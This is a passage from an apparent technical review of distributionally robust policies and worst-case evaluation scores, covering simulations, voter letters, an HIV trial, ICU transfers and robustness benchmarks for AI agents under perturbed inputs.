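Blanchet and colleagues gave the policies two scores at each of six test radii. The first was the robust value at that radius. The second was a sampled minimum, for which they made 100 test sets, shifted each in a random direction by exactly the test radius, and kept the lowest average reward.

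| Test radius | Robust value, ordinary policy | Robust value, robust policy | Lowest of 100 random shifts, ordinary policy | Lowest of 100 random shifts, robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2141 | 0.2164 | 0.2602 | 0.2613 |
| 0.06 | 0.1783 | 0.1805 | 0.2545 | 0.2563 |
| 0.10 | 0.1546 | 0.1574 | 0.2516 | 0.2532 |
| 0.20 | 0.1132 | 0.1170 | 0.2443 | 0.2461 |
| 0.30 | 0.0840 | 0.0882 | 0.2378 | 0.2397 |
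| 0.40 | 0.0601 | 0.0646 | 0.2305 | 0.2329 |

The radius affects the robust value far more than the choice of policy does. Increasing the radius from 0.02 to 0.40 lowers the robust policy's value by 0.152, while the two policies differ by at most 0.0045 at any given radius. The robust policy ranks first at every radius.

The robust policy's lead is small but too large to be chance, since the standard errors are at most 0.0005. Some of the lead probably comes from protection against sampling error, because at a test radius of 0.2 it shrinks from 0.0146 with 500 training cases to 0.0035 with 2,500. Doubling the training data helps more than robust training does. An ordinary policy trained on 1,000 cases has a robust value of 0.1031, compared with 0.0998 for a robust policy trained on 500.

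### Worst shifts and random shifts

Across 100 random shifts at a radius of 0.40, the robust policy's lowest average reward was 0.2329. That is more than three times its robust value at the same radius, and higher than its robust value even at a radius of 0.02. A random shift makes some good cases rarer and others more common, so most of its effects on the average cancel out, unlike those of the worst shift.

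By a rough calculation, if the cases fall into 50 equally common categories, the worst shift within a small radius δ changes the mean reward about seven times as much as a typical random shift of the same size. The change in the mean is about √(2δ × variance) times the correlation, across categories, between the reward and the change in probability. This correlation is −1 for the worst shift and typically about 1/7 in either direction for a random shift, because the changes can point in 49 independent directions and 1/√49 is 1/7.

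For policy A at a radius of 0.01, the worst shift lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.855. A typical random shift changes it by only 0.006, and the lowest of 100 random shifts is about 0.885. Trying more random shifts hardly helps, since fewer than one in a billion billion would produce even 90% of the worst drop. With more categories, random shifts have even less effect on the success rate.

A sampled minimum over random shifts is therefore a poor estimate of the robust value. It may still be closer than the robust value to the reward the policy will receive, if real shifts are mostly unrelated to reward. But many real shifts affect reward systematically. For example, a hospital with sicker patients has more of the cases in which any treatment policy does badly.

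### Training for the right kind of shift

Wang and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which the responses shift but the mix of situations stays the same. They compared a policy trained for shifts in the responses with one trained for joint shifts of the same radius, and scored both on the worst shift in responses. With 19,500 training cases and a radius of 0.1, the first policy had a robust value of 0.168 and the second 0.062. The lowest averages over 100 random shifts in responses were much closer, at 0.217 and 0.202.

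Here the choice of policy matters about as much as the radius. Raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the first policy's robust value by 0.148, while at a radius of 0.05 the two policies' robust values differ by 0.165. Training for the wrong kind of shift can evidently lower worst-case reward a lot. However, the two training methods also used different estimators, so the shape of the set may not explain the whole difference.

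The first method also had the advantage of a correct assumption, since Wang and colleagues built the data so that only the responses would change. For a similar reason, *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes it as unfair to compare its own uncertainty set, which requires prior knowledge of how the system can behave, directly with sets that need no such knowledge.

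### Guessing the contents of an urn

The next two examples concern uncertainty from a small sample. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) compares "as-if" rules, which treat estimates as true, with rules that allow for estimation error.

They begin with an urn that holds an unknown share θ of black balls. A player draws 50 balls, replacing each one, and guesses θ. The player earns 1 minus the squared error of the guess. The as-if rule guesses the share of black balls in the sample. A more cautious rule gives the sample a weight of 0.9 and the midpoint, 1/2, a weight of 0.1. With a weight of λ on the sample, the expected squared error is

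λ² × θ(1 − θ)/50 + (1 − λ)² × (θ − 1/2)².

The first term is the error from random sampling, and the second is the error from leaning toward 1/2. If half the balls are black, the as-if rule has an expected error of 0.0050 and the cautious rule 0.0041. If all the balls are the same color, the as-if rule makes no error and the cautious rule has an error of 0.0025. Averaged over all values of θ with equal weight, the error is 0.0033 for the as-if rule and 0.0035 for the cautious rule.

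The cautious rule therefore does better in the worst case, while the as-if rule does better on average. The best weight on the sample is about 0.87 for the worst case and 0.96 for the average, so some caution improves the average too, but less caution is needed than for the worst case.

### When to replace a bus engine

Blesch and Eisenhauer then apply the same comparison to a decision over many steps. Each month, the manager of a bus fleet either replaces a bus's engine, at a cost of 50, or maintains it, at a cost that rises with the miles since the last replacement. The manager doesn't know how far the bus will travel each month. The data are 4,292 monthly records of 37 buses, from a 1987 study by the economist John Rust.

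The as-if rule uses the observed frequencies of monthly mileage. The robust rules solve the robust Bellman equation with KL sets, whose radius depends on how confident the manager wants to be that the set contains the true frequencies. Blesch and Eisenhauer set the radius as if there were 55 records for each level of accumulated mileage. With three possible monthly mileages, the radius is about 0.013 for 50% confidence and about 0.054 for 95% confidence.

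Under the robust rules, the manager keeps old engines longer. In one simulated history, the manager replaced the engine after 20 months, at 60,000 miles, under the as-if rule, and four months later under the rule with 95% confidence. In the worst distribution, buses travel farther each month, but the maintenance cost depends on the mileage at the start of the month, which makes maintenance more attractive.

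When the simulated buses followed the worst distribution in the 95% set, the as-if rule did about 14% worse than the manager would have expected from the estimates. A robust rule would not have saved the full 14%, because heavier use raises costs whatever the manager does.

The robust rules did better than the as-if rule only when the shift was large enough. The rule built for 50% confidence did better once the buses followed the worst distribution of a set with more than 20% confidence. For the rule built for 95% confidence, the set's confidence level had to exceed 50%. Each rule began to do better at roughly a quarter to a third of the KL radius it was built for.

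This is roughly what to expect if the loss grows with the square of the gap between the shift a rule was built for and the actual shift. In that case, a rule built for a shift of size s beats a rule built for no shift once the actual shift exceeds s/2. For small KL sets, shifting an average half as far requires a quarter of the radius.

Blesch and Eisenhauer also compared the rules across the whole range of possible mileage distributions, using a grid of 36 distributions with probabilities in steps of 0.1. For each one they drew 100 samples of 55 months, worked out the rules from each sample and simulated the results. Neither the as-if rule nor a mildly robust rule did better on all 36 distributions, so the ranking depended on the method of combining the results across distributions.

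| Criterion | Best confidence level | Corresponding KL radius | Rank of the as-if rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 36% | 0.008 | Last |
| Minimax regret | 10% | 0.002 | Second |
| Average with equal weights | 0% (the as-if rule) | 0 | First |

Even under maximin, the best radius is only about a seventh of the one for 95% confidence. A likely reason is that the robust rules use rectangular sets, which allow each level of accumulated mileage to have its own worst distribution, whereas in the simulation every bus has the same distribution at all levels. A manager who chose 95% out of habit would be preparing for worse conditions than any on the grid.

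The study gives less information about how much money is at stake. It compares minimum performance on a scale from 0 to 1, which shows which rule is best but not how much the others cost. Blesch and Eisenhauer also set the costs of maintenance and replacement higher than Rust's estimates, because uncertainty about mileage had little effect on the decisions with his figures. The choice of rule would matter less for a fleet with Rust's costs.

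### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory from AI alignment research. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions for whatever it cannot assign probabilities to, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value. It learns in a way that keeps later choices consistent with its original plan. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version and compared it with ordinary Bayesian agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Given the same single distribution, the two kinds of agent behaved identically.

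In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, so past results don't reliably predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. The largest possible regret per step is 0.3 for the second arm and 0.5 for the first.

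The Bayesian agents that did worse were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that gave equal weight to all permitted combinations would also choose the second arm. The test therefore shows the danger of a badly chosen prior more than an advantage of maximin over averaging.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The infra-Bayesian agent made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy. But it was given the exact payoffs and predictor accuracy, so the result concerns how an agent should respond to being predicted and has little bearing on worst-case scores.

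In the most informative test, the agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. A safe world has no trap. Each Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is measured against an agent that knows everything about its world.

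| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a very wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. Thompson sampling, a different method of exploring, barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

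In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowered its reward. The regrets imply that each run had 100 steps and that the trap went off 1% of the time. An agent that always chose the better arm in a safe world would earn about 70 per run. The infra-Bayesian agent typically earned about 30, because it almost always chose the worse arm.

If the chance of a risky world is q, the arm that earns more in a safe world earns an average of 0.7 − 10q per step, and the other earns 0.3. The two are equal at q = 0.04, so caution earns more on average when q is above 4%. A Bayesian agent that began with even a 5% chance of a risky world would therefore have reason to avoid the trap. The infra-Bayesian agent is most useful to a designer who cannot tell whether the chance is above or below 4%, and who would much rather lose 40 in a safe world than risk losing 1,000 in a risky one.

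### Whether real shifts resemble simulated ones

The investigators chose every shift in these experiments, and their choices partly determined which policy won. A policy trained on a set of distributions has an advantage when the test uses the worst distribution in that set. With unlimited data and perfect training, no other policy of the same type could score higher on that test. Random shifts remove this advantage, but real populations don't differ in random directions. A simulation can show how a policy responds to a given shift, but not how likely that shift is.

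The real environment can also be more rewarding than the simulated one. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025), agents learned to invest in a simulated version of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, before being tested on the index's actual history. They invested too little because they had learned how much to invest from a less rewarding market. Robust training could not correct this, because it makes an agent more cautious and these agents needed to take more risk. It did help control risk, including the size of falls from a previous peak, but the agents still ended with less wealth than they could have had.

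## Evidence from populations that differ

Records from real populations avoid one weakness of simulations, because nobody designs the shift between populations to suit a policy. An evaluator can calculate a policy's robust value from the records of some places, then measure its reward in others. Few studies with suitable records make this comparison. More often, researchers train one policy for the worst case and another for the average, then compare their rewards in a new place, which tests the training method rather than the robust value as a score.

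### Letters to voters in 101 cities

Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, researchers sent letters to randomly chosen households to test whether social pressure makes people vote. Blanchet and colleagues used the records of 180,002 voters in the experiment, each from a different household. On average, five in nine voters received nothing and one in nine received each of four letters. The first letter appealed to civic duty, and the second told voters that researchers would see whether they voted. The third listed the household's past voting records. The fourth also listed the neighbors' records and warned that the neighbors would learn who had voted this time.

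The reward is 1 if the person votes and 0 otherwise, minus a cost that depends on the action. Without costs, the neighbors letter would tend to be the best choice for everyone. Blanchet and colleagues therefore set each cost near the average turnout under that action, at 0.30 for sending nothing and 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.38 for the letters. The average reward of every action is then about zero, so a policy can do better only by choosing different actions for different people.

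Each of the 101 cities was left out in turn, and policies trained on the other 100 were scored on it. Each policy is a small decision tree that assigns an action after two tests of a voter's characteristics, such as year of birth or household size. The table summarizes the 101 scores for the ordinary tree and for robust trees trained with KL sets of four sizes.

| Training radius | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest city | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
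|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary tree) | 0.039 | 0.099 | −0.284 | −0.110 | −0.069 | −0.036 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.099 | −0.232 | −0.101 | −0.049 | −0.022 |
| 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.090 | −0.231 | −0.079 | −0.052 | −0.022 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.086 | −0.231 | −0.068 | −0.041 | −0.019 |
| 0.4 | 0.038 | 0.086 | −0.231 | −0.068 | −0.043 | −0.020 |

The robust trees score higher than the ordinary tree at the low end, and their means are at most 0.002 lower. The tree for radius 0.1 has a higher mean than the ordinary tree, but the difference could be chance because the standard error of each mean is about 0.01. Comparing the trees city by city would be more precise.

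Some of the improvement at the low end may come from the scoring method. As in the earlier shop example, it weights the matching records, by 1.8 where the policy sends nothing and by 9 where it sends a letter. In a city with 200 voters, a policy that sends everyone the neighbors letter would have a standard error of about 0.10, compared with about 0.04 for a policy that sends nothing. A tree that sends fewer letters will therefore tend to have a narrower spread of scores and a higher minimum, even if it earns the same in every city. The cities have an average of 1,782 voters. If each had about 700, the extra noise from sending everyone a letter would be as large as the difference in spread between the ordinary tree and the tree for radius 0.4.

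### Robust value and actual turnout

The robust value of a policy that never sends a letter follows from the turnouts and costs. The policy's reward in any city is the turnout minus 0.30, and turnout without a letter is about 30% overall. Blanchet and colleagues used a candidate radius of 0.2 because about 90% of the shifts they estimated between groups of cities were smaller. At this radius, turnout in the worst distribution is 5%, so the policy's robust value is −0.25.

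The tree for radius 0.4 comes close to this policy. In the example Blanchet and colleagues show, it sends nothing to most voters, because almost all were born after 1917 and live in households of fewer than six. Its lowest score in any city was −0.231, so a guarantee of −0.25 would have held. But it scored at least −0.068 in 95% of the cities, which corresponds to a turnout of about 23%, compared with 5% for a score of −0.25.

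Lowering turnout from 30% to 23% requires a KL divergence of only 0.011. For this policy, a radius of 0.011 would have given a valid guarantee in about 95% of the cities, although the candidate radius was 18 times as large. Much of the estimated difference between cities must have come from features that hardly affected turnout or from noise in the estimates. A large shift also did no obvious harm to the sepsis policy.

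At a radius of 0.4, the guarantee for sending nothing is vacuous because it equals −0.30, the lowest reward that sending nothing can earn. About 70% of people who receive no letter do not vote, so a radius of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36, is enough to include a distribution in which nobody votes. If nobody votes, the best action is the cheapest, which helps to explain why the robust tree sends so few letters. Blanchet and colleagues also point out that sending nothing has the least variable reward. Sending nothing and sending the neighbors letter both earn about zero under the nominal distribution, but at a radius of 0.2 the guarantee is −0.25 for sending nothing and −0.28 for the neighbors letter.

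Robust training could change the policy here only because the actions have different costs. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that training a classifier for the worst case over KL and similar sets can produce one that just fits the training distribution. They recommended more structured sets, in which groups of cases become more or less common together. If every action in Michigan had cost the same, the reward would have had only two values, and the robust ranking would have matched the average one until the guarantees became vacuous. The robust trees therefore depended heavily on the choice of costs.

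### Women in an HIV trial

Clinical trials often underrepresent some kinds of patients. Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, studied women in ACTG 175, a trial of four treatments in which only 368 of the 2,139 participants with HIV were women. Earlier research had found that the entry criteria of many trials by the group that ran ACTG 175 would have excluded 28% to 68% of the HIV-positive women in a cohort that researchers consider representative.

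Mo and colleagues compared two of the treatments, didanosine alone and zidovudine combined with zalcitabine, using data from the 1,085 patients who had received one or the other. The outcome was the 20-week change, approximately, in each patient's CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell per cubic millimeter of blood. Didanosine was better by an average of 9.0 cells among men but only 1.4 among women.

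The robust rules allow for shifts in the mix of 12 recorded traits, such as age, weight and sex, but assume that patients with the same traits respond in the same way. Such a shift matters because the rules choose a treatment from a weighted sum of the traits. A rule this simple cannot give every group of patients its best treatment, so the best rule depends on how common each group is. If a rule could use the traits in any way, the shift would not matter, because the best treatment for each kind of patient would stay the same.

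Mo and colleagues score a rule by its worst-case advantage over the opposite rule, not by the worst-case CD4 count. Patients who do badly on both treatments therefore have no special influence on which distribution is worst. In the Michigan study, by contrast, a city with low turnout lowers every policy's score.

The training set for the rules had 651 patients, including 108 women. Data from 50 of the other 72 women helped set the size of the uncertainty set, and data from the remaining 22 formed the test set. The process was repeated 1,500 times with different random splits.

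| Rule | Average rise in CD4 count among the test women |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 |
| Residual weighted learning, a related method without a worst case | 10.8 |
| Robust, size set from the traits of 50 women | 11.2 |
| Robust, size set from the treatments and outcomes of 50 women | 11.8 |
| Robust, best size in hindsight | 13.9 |

The last result shows what a robust rule could have achieved with the best size, which nobody could have known in advance. The two rules that an evaluator could have used beat the ordinary one by 0.6 and 1.2 cells, and each average has a standard error of about 0.85. That standard error understates the uncertainty for other women with HIV, because all 1,500 splits reuse the same 180 women.

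Mo and colleagues suggest two reasons why the 50 women did not lead to the best size. Their model of treatment effects may not have worked well for women, and a few patients had extreme changes in CD4 count, which make averages over small samples unreliable. Judging by the standard errors, the score on 22 women typically varied by about 33 cells from one split to the next. A similar calculation gives about 22 cells for 50 women. Two rules that agree on most patients share much of this noise, but the noise is still large compared with a difference of 3 cells.

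The best size also has little to do with how much women differ from the trial population. Mo and colleagues measure size with a constant c. Each distribution in the set assigns every patient a new probability, and the root mean square of the ratios of new to old probabilities can be at most c, so c = 1 allows no shift. Women were 17% of the training patients, so c = 2.5 is enough to include a population of only the women in the training data. The best c in hindsight was 16.2, which is large enough to include populations of just three of the 651 training patients.

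The result can also depend on a few people. Mo and colleagues point to six women with a record of homosexual activity. Four took the combination and gained an average of 76 cells, while two took didanosine and lost an average of 112. As c grows, the rule's weight on this trait rises from −0.40 to about zero, which makes the combination more likely for these women. Mo and colleagues see this as part of the reason for the higher scores. But the rule's constant term also falls from −0.02 to −0.61, which favors didanosine for everyone and more than cancels the change. Switching all six women from didanosine to the combination would raise the estimated average for the 180 women by about 5.9 cells, which is more than the best robust rule's lead of 3.3 over the ordinary one.

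In simulations with less noisy outcomes, 50 cases from the target population were enough. When the two populations differed most, the ordinary rule achieved 17% of the value of the best possible linear rule, while the robust rules achieved more than 90%. When the populations were the same, using 50 outcomes to choose the size of the set lowered a rule's value by 11%, because chance results sometimes made the set larger than necessary. Using the traits alone lowered the value by 2%.

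### Transfers to intensive care

A hospital-wide policy raises another difficulty, because many small errors can combine. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) examined when to move patients from an ordinary ward to intensive care before they deteriorate, in *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*. They used records of 174,632 hospital stays, after exclusions, from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. Each ward patient receives a severity score from 1 to 10 every six hours. A threshold policy transfers every patient whose score is at or above a chosen level, if a bed is free. A low threshold saves lives but fills the intensive care unit.

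Grand-Clément and colleagues used the records to estimate the probability of moving from each score to every other score, to recovery, to death on the ward or to an emergency transfer. They then ran a simulated hospital with these probabilities and with altered ones. Their confidence intervals extend only about 0.0001 to 0.001 on either side of each estimate, somewhat further above than below. Errors this small can still add up over a hospital stay. If the chance of death rises by 0.0005 in every six-hour period, a patient who spends five days on the ward has about one percentage point more risk of dying.

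They built several uncertainty sets around the estimates. A rectangular set lets the probabilities for each severity score vary separately within their intervals. Two other sets model all patients' progress as mixtures of eight shared patterns and let only the patterns vary, so patients with similar scores get better or worse together. They used the smallest margin of error for one of these two sets and estimated the margins for the other from 10,000 randomly drawn versions of the probabilities.

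| Altered probabilities | Change in mortality | Change in length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random draws from the confidence intervals | 3.8% on average, 8.8% at most | 0.3% to 1.0% on average, depending on the policy |
| Worst case, shared patterns, smallest margins | Up 18% to 23% | Up by as much as 2.5% |
| Worst case, shared patterns, estimated margins | Up 40% to 50% | Up by as much as 5% |
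| Worst case, rectangular set | Up 40% to 50% | Up by as much as 5% |

Random errors mostly cancel out, as random shifts did in Blanchet and colleagues' simulation. The worst case for the rectangular set lowers every probability of recovery and raises every probability of death as far as the set allows. Grand-Clément and colleagues think the errors are unlikely to line up this way. They expect the true worst case to lie between those of the two sets with shared patterns, so mortality could be about 20% to 50% higher than estimated. This range depends on a few probabilities that fall slightly outside the original confidence intervals (20 of the 130 in one worst case).

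With either of the shared-pattern sets, lower thresholds still reduce mortality and increase the use of intensive care, as they do with the estimated probabilities. The worst case makes every policy look worse but doesn't change their order by mortality. The worst case matters more when a hospital has to stay within a limit, such as keeping average intensive care occupancy below 72%. With the estimated probabilities, managers could meet this limit with a threshold of 5, which transfers 27% of patients early. In the worst case for the set with the smallest margins, occupancy at that threshold would rise to 74%. A threshold of 6 transfers 10% of patients early and keeps occupancy at 71.9% even in that worst case.

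Here the cautious choice is to transfer fewer patients. When Grand-Clément and colleagues instead scored policies by a reward for each patient's health, the best threshold was 6 for the estimated probabilities and 5 for the worst case, so the cautious choice was to transfer more patients. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the best threshold for the worst case is never higher than the best one for the estimated probabilities. A hospital therefore has to decide which outcome it wants to protect before it can use a worst-case score to choose how many patients to transfer.

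The estimated and altered probabilities all describe the same 21 hospitals, and the deaths were simulated. The results show that a small coordinated error could do serious harm, but they do not measure how often the probabilities at another hospital would differ in that way. Holding out one hospital at a time, as Blanchet and colleagues did with cities, would measure this.

### Dose predictions and satellite images

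Evaluating finished models is closer to what most users of a worst-case score need. Li and colleagues compared four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, using the records of 4,788 patients. The best dose can vary tenfold between patients, and doctors usually find it by trial and error. An earlier study had found that a simple linear model predicted doses at least as well on average as several more complicated ones. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether it did as well for the patients whose doses were hardest to predict.

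Subpopulations were defined by all the recorded traits, including genetic markers and other illnesses, and each model was judged by its average squared error on the subpopulation where it did worst. The linear model did about as well as ridge regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, at every subpopulation size down to 5% of patients. As with hospital mortality, worst-case error gave no reason to change the models' ranking.

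In the study, all four models had larger errors on the worst-off 5% of patients, up to six times the average. At six times the average, these patients account for 30% of the total error. A clinic could use this finding to decide which patients need closer monitoring. However, all the patients came from one collection of records, so the study did not test whether the worst-case error predicts performance at a new clinic.

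Li and colleagues' second study did include a test on later data. The models classified satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The study used 76,863 training images and 11,483 validation images from before 2014, and 22,108 test images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the models had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, before training on satellite images. Their accuracy on the older images was about 60%. It fell by 7% on the newer images, and by 30% on those from Africa, where they did worst.

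The fourth model started from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Li and colleagues chose a version about as accurate on the older images as the other three models, so that average accuracy gave no basis for choosing among the four. They defined subpopulations by each image's true category and by recorded details such as location, region and cloud cover. They included the category because some types of land use are much harder to recognize than others.

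Li and colleagues report that the model with the best worst-case score, calculated from the older images, also does best on the newer ones. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a worst-case score can help to choose a model for new conditions. But it is a single choice among four models, which a random pick would get right a quarter of the time. Earlier research had also shown that models based on CLIP did well on this dataset, so Li and colleagues had reason to expect the fourth model to do well on the newer images. A stronger test would use many models and many shifts, and measure how well the worst-case ranking matched the ranking under the new conditions.

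The score could also be useful for ranking models without being a valid guarantee. A subpopulation set can make African images more common, but it cannot represent changes in how buildings in Africa look by 2017. A model that does well on rare kinds of old images may also tend to do well on new ones, but coverage does not explain this tendency.

### When people respond differently

Mo and colleagues' treatment rules and Li and colleagues' scores both assume that only the mix of cases changes. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced WhyShift, a collection of real shifts, and tested how common other changes are. They trained models in about 86,000 configurations on five tabular datasets. The most common shifts were in how the outcome depended on the recorded traits, not in the mix of traits. If the same is true elsewhere, sets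 of distributions that vary only the mix will often leave out the true one.

In one simulation by Mo and colleagues, the population had two hidden groups that responded differently to treatment, and their shares changed between training and testing. Group membership was not recorded, so patients with the same recorded traits responded differently in the new population. In the most extreme case, one group fell from 75% of the training population to 10% of the test population, and the ordinary rule had a value of 1.14, compared with 1.67 for the best linear rule. Using 50 new outcomes to set the size of the uncertainty set recovered 24% of this difference. Using the patients' traits alone recovered only 3%, because this method still relied on the old, now wrong, estimates of how patients respond.

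A new mix of traits is much easier to study than a new pattern of responses, because old records contain no examples of the new responses. Some researchers therefore simulate part of the shift. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses the Michigan voter data, with some cities for training and others for testing, and adds simulated printing costs that differ between cities, so that the reward for sending the same letter to the same kind of voter clearly changes. But a campaign could find out printing costs before it sent any letters, whereas it could not look up how voters in a new city would react to the letters.

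## Worst-case scores in tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by using tools, such as a browser, a database or a program that runs code. Unlike people who study hospitals or voters, its evaluators can repeat the same task with a reworded request, a broken tool or a new random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run). The uncertainty set is then a list of these conditions, and the evaluator measures the agent's average reward under each one. If the evaluator knew these averages exactly, the lowest would also be a lower bound on the average reward under any mixture of the listed conditions. In practice, the evaluator estimates each average from a limited number of runs, and the list leaves out most of the conditions the agent will meet in use.

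### Averages and minima over a list

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, defines two scores for an agent that attempts N tasks under M perturbations, which are changes to a task's wording, information or tools. Let s(i, m) be 1 if the agent completes task i under perturbation m and 0 if it fails. The first score is the average over all the attempts, and the second is the average of each task's lowest result:

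RobustSucc = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σₘ s(i, m)

WorstSucc = (1/N) Σᵢ minₘ s(i, m)

Suppose agent F has these results on five tasks under four conditions.

| Task | Original request | Reworded request | Missing detail | Tool error | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

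F succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, so its RobustSucc is 0.8. Its WorstSucc is 0.2, because it completes only one of the five tasks, task 1, under every condition. Its robust value, the lowest average for any one of the four conditions, is 0.8. WorstSucc cannot exceed this robust value, because under WorstSucc an adversary can pick a different condition for each task, much as a rectangular set allows separate transition probabilities for each state.

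Two other agents, G and H, also succeed in 16 attempts each. Agent G always completes the first four tasks and never completes the fifth. Agent H completes every task under three conditions but only one task when there is a tool error.

| Agent | Average over all attempts | Lowest average under one condition | Average of per-task minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| G | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
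| H | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The middle column is useful to a company whose tools might all break at once. The last column is more useful if someone may be looking for the most damaging condition for each task.

A worst-case score can also cover repeated runs of the same prompt. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) uses worst@k, the lowest score among k sampled answers to each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The paper's training method raised worst@32 by 6.1 and 7.8 points for two mathematics models. When answers are either right or wrong, worst@k is the chance that all k are right, so it depends heavily on k. An agent that answers every prompt correctly with probability 0.9 has a worst@32 of 0.9³², or about 0.03. An agent that is always right on 90% of prompts and always wrong on the others has the same average score, but its worst@32 is 0.9.

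### Missed failures and unlucky runs

The lowest score in a sample of tests can be higher than the agent's true worst-case score if the evaluator never tried the conditions under which the agent fails. If an agent fails in one situation out of 1,000, the chance that it passes all of 1,000 random tests is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. The evaluator needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Random tests are slow to find the worst condition, as random shifts were in the simulations.

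A sampled minimum can also be too low, because the agent may have been unlucky under the condition with the lowest score. Suppose the true success rate is 0.8 under each of 20 conditions, and the evaluator runs the agent 25 times under each. The 20 scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the lowest is about 0.64 on average. The table shows how this average depends on the amount of testing.

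| Conditions | Runs under each | True robust value | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 0.8 | 0.785 |

Testing an agent under more conditions can lower its worst-case score even if the agent has not changed. If one agent faces 5 conditions and an equally good one faces 100, the first will score about 0.12 higher. A longer list of conditions is more likely to include one that reveals a real weakness, but it also makes an unlucky low result more likely. Only more runs under each condition reduce the effect of luck.

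Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove limits on the mirror image of this error, in which someone tests M candidates and reports the best score. With the signs reversed, the same limits apply to the lowest score. If the errors are independent and V is the sum of the variances of the M scores, the expected lowest score is at most

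√((M − 1)/(2M)) × √V

below the true minimum. For the 20 conditions with 25 runs each, V is 20 × 0.0064 = 0.128, so the limit is 0.25, compared with an actual shortfall of 0.16. The shortfall is largest when the conditions are equally hard. If the true rate is 0.4 under one condition and 0.8 under the others, that one condition will almost always have the lowest score, and the expected minimum is very close to 0.4.

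Using the same tasks under every condition helps because an unusually hard sample of tasks then lowers all the scores together. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of one language model on exam questions, with a budget of 64 questions. On average, the best score was too high by 3.1 percentage points when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered eight questions of its own. Part of the difference arises because sharing gives each configuration eight times as many questions.

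The evaluator can also use half the runs to identify the worst condition and the other half to score it. With 20 equally hard conditions, this gives the correct value of 0.8 on average. If the conditions differ, the result tends to be too high, because the evaluator may pick the wrong condition from the first half of the runs.

### Altered inputs

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law and gives partial credit, while Toolathlon has long tasks in ordinary software and scores them as success or failure. The study changed one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the description of the tools. Each change removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant or inserted something false, for a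 total of 12 kinds of change.

Every model attempted each task once in its original form and once with each kind of change. A language model wrote the changes, and a separate check confirmed that each changed task was still possible. When a change removed information, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Loss | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered | Loss |
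|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
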